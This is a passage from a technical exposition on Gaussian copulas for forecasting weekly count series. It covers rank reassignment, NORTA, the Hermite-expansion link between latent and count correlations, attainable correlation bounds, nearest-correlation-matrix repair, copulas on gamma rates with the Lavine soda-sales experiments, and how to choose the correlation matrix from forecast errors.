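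A forecaster can instead build each path from the model's conditional forecasts, drawing a value for the first week, feeding it back into the model as if it had been observed, drawing the second week from the updated forecast, and so on. The fourth-week values from these paths need not follow the model's direct forecast for week four, which the copula preserves. Baron and colleagues compared the two approaches with ten paths per series. On the daily series of M4, a forecasting test dataset, the copula paths had more accurate marginals at longer horizons. They attribute this to early errors that grow as draws are fed back into the model. The copula was also between 3.7 and 100 times faster, depending on the model, because it needs only one model run per series. A disagreement between the copula and the step-by-step forecasts is therefore not always a fault in the copula, but it is a reason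 to check which forecasts have been more reliable.

#### Finite samples

The marginals are exact in the distribution from which the paths are drawn, but any finite set of paths differs from that distribution by chance. The average first-week count over 100 paths has a standard deviation of √(12/100) = 0.35, so an average of 3.6 or 4.4 would not be unusual. Over 10,000 paths the standard deviation falls to 0.035. Drawing more paths usually takes little computation, but sometimes each path feeds a slow calculation, and the forecaster has time for only a few.

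### Rank reassignment

Forecasters can remove this variation by choosing the set of counts for each week in advance and using the copula only to order them. For n paths, Choi and colleagues take the marginal quantiles at the levels (1 − ½)/n, (2 − ½)/n and so on up to (n − ½)/n. They then draw n sets of latent normals and rank the draws within each week. In each week, the path with the lowest draw gets the lowest count, the path with the second-lowest draw gets the second-lowest count, and so on.

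With five paths, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the counts in the running example are 0, 2, 3, 5 and 9. The table shows both methods applied to the same illustrative latent normals for two weeks.

| Path | Latent normals | Counts by quantile transform | Counts by rank reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.00 | 5, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | −1.10, −0.50 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | 0.90, 1.30 | 7, 9 | 5, 9 |
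| 4 | −0.20, −0.90 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 5 | 1.60, 0.70 | 10, 6 | 9, 5 |

The quantile transform gives counts that average 5.2 in the first week and 4.2 in the second. Reassignment gives an average of 3.8 in both weeks, whatever the latent normals are. Two copulas compared using reassignment differ only in how they pair the counts, which is why Choi and colleagues use it in their main tests.

The fixed counts used in reassignment only approximate the marginal. With ten paths, they are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 11, which have the correct mean of 4 but a variance of 10.2 instead of 12. No path can have a week with more than 11 events, although the marginal forecast gives this a probability of 3.9%. The errors of direct draws average out over repeated simulations, but this error recurs every time and makes large totals look too rare. Both the error and reassignment's advantage over direct draws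 shrink as the number of paths grows. Reassignment is therefore most useful for comparing methods on small samples, and direct draws are better for estimating the tail of a total when the forecaster can simulate many paths.

Weather forecasters developed reordering before they combined it with Gaussian copulas. The Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues published in 2004, takes the ranks from past observations. If the third of the chosen dates was the wettest at one station and the second-wettest at another, the third simulated path gets the highest and second-highest values at those stations. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013) show in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* that this amounts to applying an empirical copula, whose dependence comes directly from the ranks of a data set. Their method takes the ranks from the current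 runs of a weather model, so the dependence can change with the weather. Past counts, unlike latent normals, often contain ties, and *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) breaks the ties at random.

The ordering can also be fitted directly. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) starts with ranks from past observations and repeatedly swaps two of them at a randomly chosen station. The algorithm tries 50,000 swaps and keeps each one only if it improves the accuracy of past joint forecasts. The marginal values stay the same whatever ordering results.

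### NORTA and other names

In operations research, the quantile transform of correlated normals is called NORTA, short for "normal to anything". The name comes from Cario and Nelson (1997), in *Modeling and Generating Random Vectors with Arbitrary Marginal Distributions and Correlation Matrix*. They wanted better inputs for stochastic simulations, which often used independent draws from standard distributions even when the real inputs were dependent. They considered the method most useful for three or more variables whose marginals come from different families. A year earlier, they had published a version for time series called "autoregressive to anything". According to Jia and colleagues, who worked out much of the construction's theory for count series, mechanical engineers call it a translational model.

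Cario and Nelson also wanted the transformed variables to have a user-specified correlation matrix. Exact marginals do not provide this, because R contains the correlations of the latent normals, and the quantile transform changes those correlations.

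## How latent correlation differs from the correlation of the counts

Two latent normals with correlation 0.5 produce counts with a correlation below 0.5. The size of the loss has an exact formula when each count is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. By the wedge formula, both counts are then 1 with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the latent correlation. Subtracting 1/4, the product of the two means, leaves a covariance of arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which Düker, Lund and Pipiras (2023) also give in *High-dimensional latent Gaussian count time series*. Each count has variance 1/4, so

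count correlation = (2/π) arcsin(ρ).

When the latent correlation ρ is 0.5, its arcsine is π/6 and the count correlation is 1/3. For the count correlation to be 0.5, the latent correlation must be sin(π/4), or about 0.71.

Some correlation disappears because the transform discards detail. Latent normals of 0.1 and 2 both become a 1, so the difference between them is lost. Counts with more possible values keep more of this detail, but their transform is usually curved as well as stepped, and Pearson correlation measures only linear association.

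### The link function

Jia and colleagues call the function that turns a latent correlation into a count correlation the link function, L. They derive it by splitting the transform into a straight line, a parabola, a cubic and so on. The pieces are the Hermite polynomials,

H_k(z) = (−1)^k e^(z²/2) · d^k/dz^k e^(−z²/2),

of which the first three after H₀ = 1 are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. These polynomials suit normal variables because different ones are uncorrelated. If Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normals with correlation ρ, then H_j(Z₁) and H_k(Z₂) have correlation 0 when j and k differ, and ρ^k when both equal k.

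Write the quantile transform as G(z) = Q(Φ(z)) and expand it as

G(z) = μ + g₁H₁(z) + g₂H₂(z) + g₃H₃(z) + …

Since H_k(Z) has variance k!, the k-th piece contributes k! g_k² to the variance σ² of the count and k! g_k² ρ^k to the covariance of two counts with the same marginal. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the link:

L(ρ) = ℓ₁ρ + ℓ₂ρ² + ℓ₃ρ³ + …, where ℓ_k = k! g_k²/σ².

The weights ℓ_k are shares of the variance, so they are nonnegative and sum to 1. The count correlation is therefore a weighted average of ρ, ρ², ρ³, …. None of these powers exceeds ρ in absolute value, so neither does the count correlation. The first weight, ℓ₁, is the share of the count's variance that a linear function of the latent normal explains. When ρ is small, its higher powers are negligible, so the count correlation is approximately ℓ₁ρ.

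The coefficients g_k look as if they need an integral each, but for counts they reduce to a sum. Let q_n = Φ⁻¹(F(n)), the threshold that the latent normal must pass for the count to exceed n. The count is then the number of thresholds that the latent normal has passed, so G is a sum of unit steps, one at each q_n. Adding up the Hermite coefficients of these steps gives Jia and colleagues' formula:

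g_k = 1/(k! √(2π)) · Σ_n e^(−q_n²/2) H_{k−1}(q_n).

For k = 1, this is the sum of the standard normal density at all the thresholds. The yes/no count has a single threshold at 0, where the density is 0.399, so ℓ₁ = 0.399²/0.25 = 0.64. This is 2/π, the slope of the arcsine formula at ρ = 0.

The sum over n has infinitely many terms for most count distributions, but few are needed in practice because F(n) soon equals 1 to machine precision. Jia and colleagues needed 10 terms for a Poisson count with mean 0.1 and 47 for one with mean 10. They cut off the series in ρ after 25 powers, which can leave a visible error only when the latent correlation is close to 1 or −1.

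### The running example and rare counts

The weekly counts in the running example have thresholds at −1.22, −0.65, −0.23, 0.10 and so on. The density heights there are 0.189, 0.324, 0.388 and 0.397, and the full sum is g₁ = 3.25. The first weight is therefore 3.25²/12 = 0.88. The second is 0.11, which reflects the upward bend of a transform that has to produce a long right tail, and the third is below 0.001. A latent correlation of 0.5 becomes

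0.88 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.25 ≈ 0.47.

A forecaster who used the latent correlation of 0.5 as the count correlation would calculate the variance of the four-week total as 120 instead of about 115.5. For counts like these, this small error will usually matter less than uncertainty about the correlation itself.

Rare counts lose much more of the latent correlation. A Poisson count with mean 0.1 is zero 90% of the time, so most of the variation in its latent normal doesn't change the count. Its first two weights are both about 0.34, and a latent correlation of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.26 between two such counts.

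| Latent correlation | Yes/no, probability 1/2 | Running example | Poisson, mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.77 | −0.10 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Negative correlations shrink more than positive ones in the last two columns. The even powers of ρ stay positive when ρ is negative, so the squared term partly cancels the linear term. The yes/no count has no even terms, so its correlation shrinks by the same amount for ρ and −ρ.

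The table also matters for forecasters who keep R fixed while the marginals change. If weekly sales of a product fall from several units to almost none, the same latent correlation will imply a much lower count correlation. When the means are high, the two correlations are nearly equal. Kong and Lund plot the link for a Poisson count with mean 10, and it is almost the line L(ρ) = ρ.

### Different marginals

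When the two counts have different marginals, each brings its own coefficients:

L_ij(ρ) = Σ_k k! g_{i,k} g_{j,k} ρ^k / (σᵢσⱼ).

Kim, Düker and colleagues (2023) use this form in *Latent Gaussian dynamic factor modeling and forecasting for multivariate count time series*. The products g_{i,k} g_{j,k} can be negative, and the weights need not sum to 1. The count correlation still can't exceed the latent one in absolute value, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Düker and colleagues show that L_ij is strictly increasing, so a higher latent correlation always means a higher count correlation.

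### Which correlations are attainable

A correlation of exactly 1 requires one count to be an increasing straight-line function of the other. Counts with identical marginals can manage this by being equal, but counts with different marginals usually can't. Take two yes/no events with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. Even if the rare event only ever happens together with the common one, the common one still happens without it 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues' formula for the highest correlation gives

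√(0.1 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.9)) = 1/3.

A correlation of −1 is harder still for counts with no upper limit. The second count would have to fall along a straight line as the first rose, and would eventually go below zero. The lowest correlation comes from pairing high values of one count with low values of the other as far as possible, by setting N₁ = Q(U) and N₂ = Q(1−U) for one uniform variable U. Kong and Lund work out the expected product of such a pair for Poisson counts, and the same steps apply to any count distribution:

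E[N₁N₂] = Σ_j Σ_k max(1 − F(j) − F(k), 0).

In the running example, the sum is 6.75, so the covariance is 6.75 − 16 = −9.25 and the lowest attainable correlation is −9.25/12 = −0.77. For two Poisson counts with mean 0.1, every term of the sum is zero, because one count can always be zero when the other is not. The covariance is then −0.1² = −0.01, and the lowest correlation that any joint distribution can give the two counts is −0.1.

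The correlation of a mixed pair can be restricted at both ends. If one count follows the running example and the other is Poisson with mean 0.1, their correlation must lie between −0.37 and 0.75. In *Generation of Multivariate Discrete Data*, Cheng and Demirtas (2026) describe a quick way to find such limits, based on the Hoeffding and Fréchet bounds. The forecaster simulates a large sample from each marginal, sorts both in the same order and calculates their correlation, which approximates the upper limit. Sorting one sample in reverse and recalculating the correlation approximates the lower limit.

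The Gaussian copula can produce the full range of attainable correlations for any pair of counts. It reaches the two extremes at latent correlations of 1 and −1, and because the count correlation varies continuously with the latent correlation, it also takes every value in between. Jia and colleagues prove this for equal marginals, and Kim and colleagues extend it to unequal ones. Several older models for count series cover less of the range. For example, the first-order integer autoregression, in which each count consists of survivors from the previous count plus new arrivals, cannot produce negative correlations.

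This result is about one number for one pair, and it doesn't extend to every table of correlations among three or more counts.

### Solving for the latent correlation

A forecaster who wants a particular count correlation has to invert L to find the latent correlation that produces it. Operations researchers call this correlation matching. For most counts the inverse has no closed formula, but L is increasing, so each attainable target has exactly one solution, and a simple search will find it. For a target of 0.5 in the running example, latent correlations of 0.50 and 0.55 give count correlations of 0.469 and 0.519, and narrowing the interval leads to a latent correlation of 0.53. The Poisson count with mean 0.1 needs a latent correlation of about 0.76 for the same target.

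When there are many pairs to solve, tabulating the link between latent correlation and count correlation once is faster. Crawford, Düker and colleagues (2026), in *Analytic Standard Errors for Latent Gaussian Discrete-Valued Multivariate Time Series*, evaluate the link on a grid of latent correlations from −1 to 1, swap inputs and outputs, and fit a smooth curve through the points. If the target is outside the attainable range, they set the latent correlation to 1 or −1. This keeps the software running, but a forecaster should know when it happens. In the running example, a target of −0.9 would return a latent correlation of −1 and counts with a correlation of −0.77, with no visible sign of an error in the simulated paths.

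### When the solved matrix is invalid

Solving for each pair's latent correlation separately can produce correlations that are incompatible with each other. A correlation matrix is valid only if it has no negative eigenvalues, because a negative eigenvalue would give some weighted sum of the variables a negative variance. The latent matrix can violate this condition even when the target matrix for the counts satisfies it, because converting count correlations to latent ones changes each entry by a different amount.

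Suppose that a busy week uses up later demand, and that the forecaster wants all six pairs of weekly counts in the running example to have correlation −0.3. These correlations form a valid matrix, and each is well inside its pair's attainable range. Solving the link gives a latent correlation of about −0.36 for each pair. But four standard normals cannot all have this correlation with each other, because the variance of their sum is 4 + 12ρ, which is negative for any common correlation ρ below −1/3.

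*Properties of the NORTA Method in Higher Dimensions* (Ghosh and Henderson, 2002) discusses an example that Li and Hammond proposed in 1975, with three uniform variables and target correlations of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. For uniform variables, the latent correlation needed for a target r is exactly 2 sin(πr/6), which gives −0.416, 0.209 and 0.813 here. These changes are small, but they take the determinant of the matrix from 0.032 to −0.020, and a valid correlation matrix can't have a negative determinant. Li and Hammond did not show that three uniform variables with the target correlations exist. Ghosh and Henderson later constructed them, so the target is possible even though a Gaussian copula can't produce it.

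To see how common the problem is, they drew 15,000 random valid correlation matrices in each of several dimensions and solved for each latent matrix, again with uniform marginals. The solution was invalid for 524 matrices in three dimensions, 1,640 in four and 10,428 in nine. By seventeen dimensions, almost all failed. The matrices that fail lie close to the edge of the valid set, and in high dimensions most of the set is close to its edge.

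Those rates are probably a poor guide to weekly forecasts, because forecasters' matrices are not random draws. For example, if all pairs have the same marginals and the same positive target correlation, the solved matrix also has one common positive correlation and is always valid. The solved matrix is more likely to be invalid when some correlations are strongly negative or the target matrix was already barely valid.

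#### Using the nearest valid matrix

The usual remedy is to replace the solved matrix with the closest valid one, most often measuring distance by the sum of squared differences between entries. Higham (2013) notes in *SIAM Conference on Computational Science and Engineering 2013 Preview* that there is only one such matrix. Higham's method of alternating projections finds it by repeating two easy corrections: replacing negative eigenvalues with zero and resetting the diagonal to 1. An adjustment between rounds makes the process settle on the nearest valid matrix rather than just any valid one. In *the nearest correlation matrix* (2013), Higham generally prefers a Newton method but considers alternating projections more flexible when there are extra constraints. R users can call the function nearPD. The distance can be weighted if some correlations are better known than others (*Matrix Nearness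 Problems Revisited*, 2026).

The repair leaves the marginals exact, but the count correlations differ from their targets. Ghosh and Henderson found that the differences were small. When they minimized the largest change to any latent correlation, that change averaged between 0.004 and 0.006.

The repair is larger in the four-week example. Because the four weeks are interchangeable and the nearest matrix is unique, its off-diagonal entries must all be equal, and the closest permitted value is −1/3. The count correlations become −0.28 instead of −0.30. This small change raises the variance of the four-week total from the 4.8 implied by the target to 48 + 144 × (−0.28), or about 7.5, which makes the standard deviation a quarter too large. The effect is large because the negative correlations nearly cancel the weekly variances, so a small error in the correlations is large relative to the variance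 that remains.

Shukla, Hasenbein and Kutanoglu (2026) needed a repair of this kind in *Using a generative model for out-of-sample testing of two-stage stochastic programs*, where they generated 800 flood scenarios for the Texas power grid from 16 detailed simulations. Their vectors had 72 entries, and a correlation matrix estimated from 16 observations of 72 variables has at least 57 zero eigenvalues. The link can easily make some of these negative, which makes the matrix invalid. They compared the correlations in the generated scenarios with the targets and judged the accuracy reasonable. A forecaster can make the same comparison without simulating by applying L to each entry of the repaired matrix.

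## Joining the underlying rates instead of the counts

Under the quantile transform, each latent normal completely determines its count. A negative binomial count is a Poisson count whose rate follows a gamma distribution, so the forecaster can instead use the copula to join the four weekly rates, then draw each week's count independently from a Poisson distribution with that week's rate.

For a count with mean m and size r, the gamma distribution of the rate has mean m, variance m²/r and a shape parameter equal to r. In the running example, the rate has mean 4, variance 8 and shape 2. Let Λᵢ be the rate for week i and Hᵢ its distribution function. One path takes three steps:

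1. Draw correlated latent normals Z₁ to Z₄, as for the quantile transform.
2. Set each rate to Λᵢ = Hᵢ⁻¹(Φ(Zᵢ)).
3. Draw each count Nᵢ from a Poisson distribution with rate Λᵢ, independently of the other weeks.

The latent normals in the earlier worked path were 0.40, 0.00, 0.97 and −0.20. The quantile transform turned them directly into the counts 5, 3, 7 and 3. Here they become the rates 4.5, 3.4, 6.5 and 2.9, and the counts still vary around these rates. At a rate of 4.5, the first count falls between 1 and 9 about 97% of the time.

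### Why the marginals are still exact

The second step is a quantile transform for a continuous distribution, so by the earlier proof each rate has exactly its intended gamma distribution. The chance of n events in week i is the Poisson probability averaged over that distribution,

P(Nᵢ = n) = ∫ e^(−λ) λⁿ/n! · hᵢ(λ) dλ,

where hᵢ is the gamma density and the integral runs over all positive rates. This integral gives the negative binomial probability. It involves only week i, so the correlations between the rates cannot change it.

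The argument also works for other rate distributions. Nguyen, Pham and Tran (2026) use the same construction with gamma, lognormal, Pareto, Weibull and inverse Gaussian rates, and allow a different distribution for each count.

Moving the copula to the rates also removes the ambiguity that Genest and Neslehova described for counts. The rates are continuous, so their joint distribution has only one copula. The counts determine that joint distribution in principle, because

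E[s₁^N₁ ⋯ s_d^N_d] = E[exp(−(1−s₁)Λ₁ − … − (1−s_d)Λ_d)]

for all s₁, …, s_d between 0 and 1, and the right-hand side, a Laplace transform, identifies the distribution of the rates. In practice nobody observes the rates, and recovering their copula from small counts would take a lot of data.

### The limit on dependence

Once the rates are known, the counts are independent, so two counts can covary only because their rates do: Cov(N₁, N₂) = Cov(Λ₁, Λ₂). Each count has variance m + m²/r, and the uncertain rate contributes only the second term. With equal marginals, dividing the covariance by the variance gives

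count correlation = rate correlation × (m²/r)/(m + m²/r) = rate correlation × m/(m+r).

The rate correlation is at most 1, so the count correlation cannot exceed m/(m+r). In the running example, the limit is 4/6, or 2/3, and the counts reach it when all four weeks share one rate. The four-week total then has a variance of 144, the largest that joined rates allow, compared with 192 for comonotone counts.

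Even with a shared rate, the four counts differ by chance. The probability that all four are zero is 1/81, or 1.2%, compared with 1/9 for comonotone counts.

The same latent correlation therefore has a weaker effect here than in the quantile transform. The table gives the count correlations for two weeks of the running example.

| Latent correlation | Correlation of the rates | Count correlation, joined rates | Count correlation, quantile transform |
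|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.80 | −0.53 | −0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

With a latent correlation of 0.5 between every pair of weeks, the total has a variance of about 94, compared with 115.5 under the quantile transform. To get a count correlation of 0.5, a forecaster needs a latent correlation of 0.77 for the rates, compared with 0.53 for the quantile transform, so copying R from one construction to the other would give the wrong spread.

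The limit depends heavily on the mean. With the size fixed at 2, it is 0.95 for a mean of 40 but only 0.05 for a mean of 0.1, because nearly all the variance of a rare count is Poisson scatter. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) describes the same pattern for lognormal rates, which allow strong dependence only when the means are large.

As r grows and the marginals approach the Poisson, the limit falls to zero. Poisson counts with known rates cannot be joined this way, because a known rate does not vary. The quantile transform still works for them. Another option is to join the waiting times between events. *Multivariate Count Autoregression* (Doukhan, Fokianos and colleagues, 2017) does this for several series observed in the same period. The method draws dependent uniforms, converts each U to an exponential waiting time −log(U)/λ, and counts how many events fit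 into one unit of time. Each count is then exactly Poisson with rate λ. If two series have equal rates and identical waiting times, their counts are identical, so this construction can reach a correlation of 1.

### Getting the rates and correlations from a model

A forecasting model that tracks an uncertain rate can supply both the gamma distributions and the correlations. Lavine and colleagues use a dynamic generalized linear model, in which each day's count is Poisson and the logarithm of its rate is a sum of known predictors, such as price and day of the week, weighted by coefficients. These coefficients can change gradually from day to day. When the forecast is made, the model has a mean and a covariance matrix for the current coefficients. The method then has four steps.

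1. **Project the log rates.** The model's equations carry the coefficients forward. They give the log rate at horizon h a mean f_h and a variance q_h, and each pair of horizons h and j a covariance q_hj.

2. **Match each log rate to a gamma distribution.** A gamma distribution with shape a and inverse scale b has mean a/b. For each horizon, solve

   ψ(a_h) − log b_h = f_h and ψ′(a_h) = q_h.

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ, and ψ′ is its derivative, the trigamma function. The left-hand sides are the mean and variance of the logarithm of a gamma variable. The only unknown in the second equation is a_h, so we can solve it first with Newton's method. The first equation then gives b_h = exp(ψ(a_h) − f_h). The marginal forecast is negative binomial with mean a_h/b_h and size a_h.

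3. **Build the copula.** Divide each covariance by the two standard deviations to get the latent correlation, q_hj/√(q_h q_j).

4. **Simulate.** Draw latent normals, convert them to gamma rates, and draw the Poisson counts.

In the running example, the log rate has mean 1.116 and variance 0.645. Since ψ′(2) = π²/6 − 1 = 0.645, the shape is 2. Since ψ(2) = 0.423, the inverse scale is exp(0.423 − 1.116) = 0.5, and the mean rate is 2/0.5 = 4.

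The correlations depend on why the log rates are uncertain. Suppose 80% of the variance of each week's log rate comes from a constant but unknown level, and the other 20% from a separate random effect for that week. Every latent correlation is then 0.8, the count correlation is 0.52, and the variance of the four-week total is about 123. Berry and West add random effects like these to their sales models to account for unpredictable extra variation. If the level drifted as a random walk, the log rates of neighbouring weeks would be more strongly correlated than those of distant weeks.

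On December 30, 2015, Lavine and colleagues' model forecast a week of sales for one soda product. In the forecast, sales on the last six days were mostly positively correlated, but sales on December 31 were nearly uncorrelated with the rest because the model had a separate coefficient for New Year's Eve.

The gamma match preserves the mean and variance of each log rate exactly, but it slightly weakens the correlations between them because the logarithm of a gamma variable is skewed. In the running example, a latent correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.49 between the log rates.

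### Simulating one period at a time

The copula replaced the slower step-by-step method, in which the forecaster feeds each simulated count back into the model before drawing the next one.

The update is easy to follow in the simple gamma-Poisson model that Harvey and Fernandes proposed in 1989. In *fable.intermittent*, Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) describe how a count of n changes the shape from a to ωa + n and the inverse scale from b to ωb + 1. The number ω is at most 1, and lower values give less weight to old data. With ω = 1 in the running example, five events in the first week change the shape from 2 to 7 and the inverse scale from 0.5 to 1.5. The mean forecast for the second week rises from 4 to 4.67. If three events occur in the second week, the mean forecast for the third falls back to 4.

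In a dynamic generalized linear model, the update also has to revise the coefficients. This changes the mean and variance of the next day's log rate, so the forecaster must solve the digamma and trigamma equations again. Every path contains different counts and needs its own solutions, so 100,000 paths over 14 days require more than a million. The copula method needs only 14, because it finds the gamma distributions before drawing any path.

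### The 2020 experiments

Lavine and colleagues first compared period-by-period simulation with the copula on a forecast of total sales over 14 days, with 100,000 draws from each. The distributions of the total were almost indistinguishable. The copula took 2.15 seconds and was about 136 times faster than period-by-period simulation, which took 292 seconds.

Both timings include a second shortcut, a look-up table of solutions to the gamma-matching equations. Without the table, the older simulation took about 1,880 seconds, so the table alone made it about six times faster. The copula accounts for the rest of the speedup.

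With 100,000 draws, the standard error of an estimated cumulative probability is at most 0.16 percentage points, so the test could have revealed fairly small differences in the middle of the distribution. But it covered one forecast from one model, and it compared two calculations with each other rather than with actual sales.

Their second experiment used actual sales of two soda items in one supermarket. They trained the models on daily data from January 2014 to June 2015. On each day of the following six months, they forecast sales for the next seven days. Each item's model first forecasts whether any sales occur and, if so, forecasts the number sold as one plus a Poisson count. The two models also share predictors from a separate model of total soda sales.

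The copula and the older simulation had nearly the same point-forecast errors at every horizon from one to seven days. Lavine and colleagues checked the weekly total forecasts with the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast distribution function evaluated at the actual outcome. Because the totals are counts, they randomized the PIT within each jump of that function, so that correct forecasts would give uniform values. The PIT values were close to uniform for both items under both methods.

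This is direct but limited evidence that the method can forecast totals well. Forecasts made on successive days overlap, so the six months provide only about 26 separate weeks. Both items also came from the same category in the same store.

| Experiment | Older simulation | Older simulation with look-up table | Copula with look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day total, 100,000 paths | about 1,880 s | 292 s | 2.15 s |
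| Two soda items, all path forecasts | 1,823 s | 310 s | 12.6 s |

The soda forecasts used only 200 draws each. They ran 25 times faster than the simulation with a look-up table, but part of that gain didn't come from the copula. The older method simulated the shared predictors, while the new one used formulas for their means and variances.

Lavine and colleagues also applied the copula across series, to web traffic from 11 categories of a news site into its News category. The joint model predicted the next five-minute counts better than separate models for each flow. However, it also had extra predictors of total traffic, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of the copula.

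### Later use

The method became the default for joint forecasts in PyBATS, a Python package by Lavine and Cron for this family of models. Users have to switch the copula off to get period-by-period simulation.

Published uses of PyBATS have not always needed joint forecasts. Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*, used it to forecast individual households' purchases, but concentrated on one week ahead. They cite the copula method as one way to extend the forecasts. Pherwani, Hass and Yanchenko (2024), in *Spatiotemporal Modeling and Forecasting at Scale with Dynamic Generalized Linear Models*, fitted 397,352 models to simulated data on people's movements. They used only marginal forecasts for their multi-step results because path forecasts would have taken longer.

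The older approach is still in use. The R package that Damato and colleagues released in 2026 uses a formula for the gamma-Poisson forecast one period ahead, but simulates longer horizons one period at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues put the copula on the rates for a different reason, to separate two causes of dependence. In their model, some zeros occur because a person is not at risk of an event, and one copula joins these zeros across counts. A second copula joins the rates of the events that can occur. They fit the model to observed counts and do not use it to forecast over time.

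### What each construction assumes

Joining the rates assumes that the counts are dependent only because of shared uncertainty about the underlying level. If the forecaster knew the true rate for every week, knowing the first week's count would not improve the forecast for the second. This assumption is reasonable when many people act separately, as when customers buy a product or patients arrive at a hospital. A popular product sells well for several weeks even though one customer's purchase does not cause another's.

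In the quantile transform, the latent normal determines the whole count, including the Poisson scatter that is treated as independent when only the rates are joined. This allows stronger dependence but doesn't explain why the counts are dependent.

The two constructions can give different joint probabilities even when their marginals and count correlations are identical. With a count correlation of 0.5 between every pair of weeks in the running example, the chance that all four weeks are empty is 1.3% under the quantile transform and 0.7% with joined rates. A forecaster who cares about this event has to decide which construction describes the process more plausibly.

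A negative binomial marginal does not imply that the underlying rate is uncertain. The same distribution arises when customers arrive at a known rate and the number of items each buys follows a logarithmic distribution. The extra variance then comes from the purchase sizes, and sales in different weeks could be independent. Joining gamma rates would still preserve the marginals, but the correlations would come from uncertainty about a rate that was known.

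Joining the rates is most suitable when the marginal forecasts come from a model that already tracks an uncertain rate, because that model also provides the correlations. But in the benchmark by Damato and colleagues, the gamma-Poisson model often had too little variance in its rates, and it ranked last of eleven methods at the 97.5% quantile on both sets of daily sales data. A model with this fault would also restrict dependence too much, because a low rate variance means a large r and therefore a low limit m/(m+r).

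The quantile transform is better when the forecaster has only the marginals, or when the marginals are not mixtures of Poisson distributions. For example, a count whose variance is below its mean cannot come from an uncertain Poisson rate. The quantile transform is also better when one count directly affects another, as when a late delivery moves orders from one week to the next. Such transfers can produce correlations below −0.53, the lowest that joined rates can reach in the running example. Reliable evidence of a correlation above m/(m+r) also rules out joined rates with those marginals.

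When the mean is large compared with the size parameter, Poisson scatter contributes little to the variance, so it matters less whether the copula joins the rates or the counts. With a mean of 400 and a size of 2, the count correlation can reach 0.995 when the rates are joined, so the two constructions give almost the same joint forecast for the same latent correlations.

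## Choosing the correlation matrix

The forecaster has to supply the correlation matrix R whether the copula joins the counts or their rates. If the forecasting model tracks an uncertain rate, the forecaster can compute R from the model's covariance matrix. A forecaster who has only the marginals must derive R from assumptions about the series, estimate it from past forecasts, or give it a simple structure.

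### Autocorrelation and forecast errors

R should describe the correlation between the errors of forecasts made at the same origin for different horizons. The autocorrelation of the series, which is the correlation between values one week apart, two weeks apart and so on, is usually the wrong choice. Neighbouring weeks are similar partly because they share a history, which the forecaster knows at the forecast origin and has already used in the marginal forecasts.

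The difference is easiest to calculate for a normal first-order autoregression, Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t, where Y is the deviation from a known mean and the shocks ε are independent with variance σ². The best forecast h periods ahead is φ^h Y_t, and its error consists of the shocks that have not happened yet:

e_h = ε_{t+h} + φε_{t+h−1} + … + φ^(h−1) ε_{t+1}.

Adding the squared weights gives Var(e_h) = σ²(1−φ^(2h))/(1−φ²). Now take a later horizon k. Every shock in e_h also enters e_k, with φ^(k−h) times the weight, and the remaining shocks in e_k are independent of e_h. The covariance is therefore φ^(k−h) Var(e_h), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

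Corr(e_h, e_k) = φ^(k−h) · √((1−φ^(2h))/(1−φ^(2k))), for h ≤ k.

The table shows the result for φ = 0.8.

| Pair of weeks | Autocorrelation | Correlation of forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The error correlations approach the autocorrelations at long horizons, where the last known value no longer helps the forecast much. They would equal the autocorrelations at every horizon if the weekly forecasts always gave the long-run distribution, regardless of that value. The right R therefore depends on both the series and the marginal forecasts, and a forecaster who improves the marginals may need to lower the correlations.

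Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, derive the error covariances for several other models. In a random walk, the errors at horizons h < k have correlation √(h/k), or 0.71 for the first two weeks. In the drifting-mean model behind exponential smoothing, their formula gives correlations between 0.19 and 0.25 over four weeks when a fifth of each shock persists. The measured autocorrelation of such a series approaches 1 as the record lengthens, so using it in R would greatly overstate the spread of the total.

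All these figures assume that the forecaster knows the model's parameters. An error in the estimated level usually raises the correlations, as in the earlier example, which used a four-week average to forecast independent demand. The variance formulas of Prak and colleagues imply a correlation of 1/(M+1) when the forecast is an average of the last M periods, and α/2 when it uses exponential smoothing with weight α on the latest observation. An average over 52 weeks gives only 0.02, and smoothing with α = 0.2 gives 0.1.

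In the autoregression, an error in the estimated mean enters the forecast for horizon h with weight 1−φ^h, because the forecast starts at the last observed value and returns to the mean. If φ = 0.8 and the estimated mean has the same variance as one shock, roughly as it would with an average of 20 observations, including this error raises the correlation between the forecast errors at horizons 1 and 2 from 0.62 to 0.64, and between those at horizons 1 and 4 from 0.34 to 0.38.

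For counts, these are approximate count correlations, so the forecaster still has to convert them to latent correlations with the link function. In the running example, a count correlation of 0.62 corresponds to a latent correlation of 0.65.

### Estimating R from past forecasts

A forecaster who has kept past forecasts can estimate the correlations without assuming a model for the series. The method uses PIT values. For continuous outcomes:

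1. For each past origin t and horizon h, compute the PIT value U_{t,h} = F_{t,h}(y_{t+h}).
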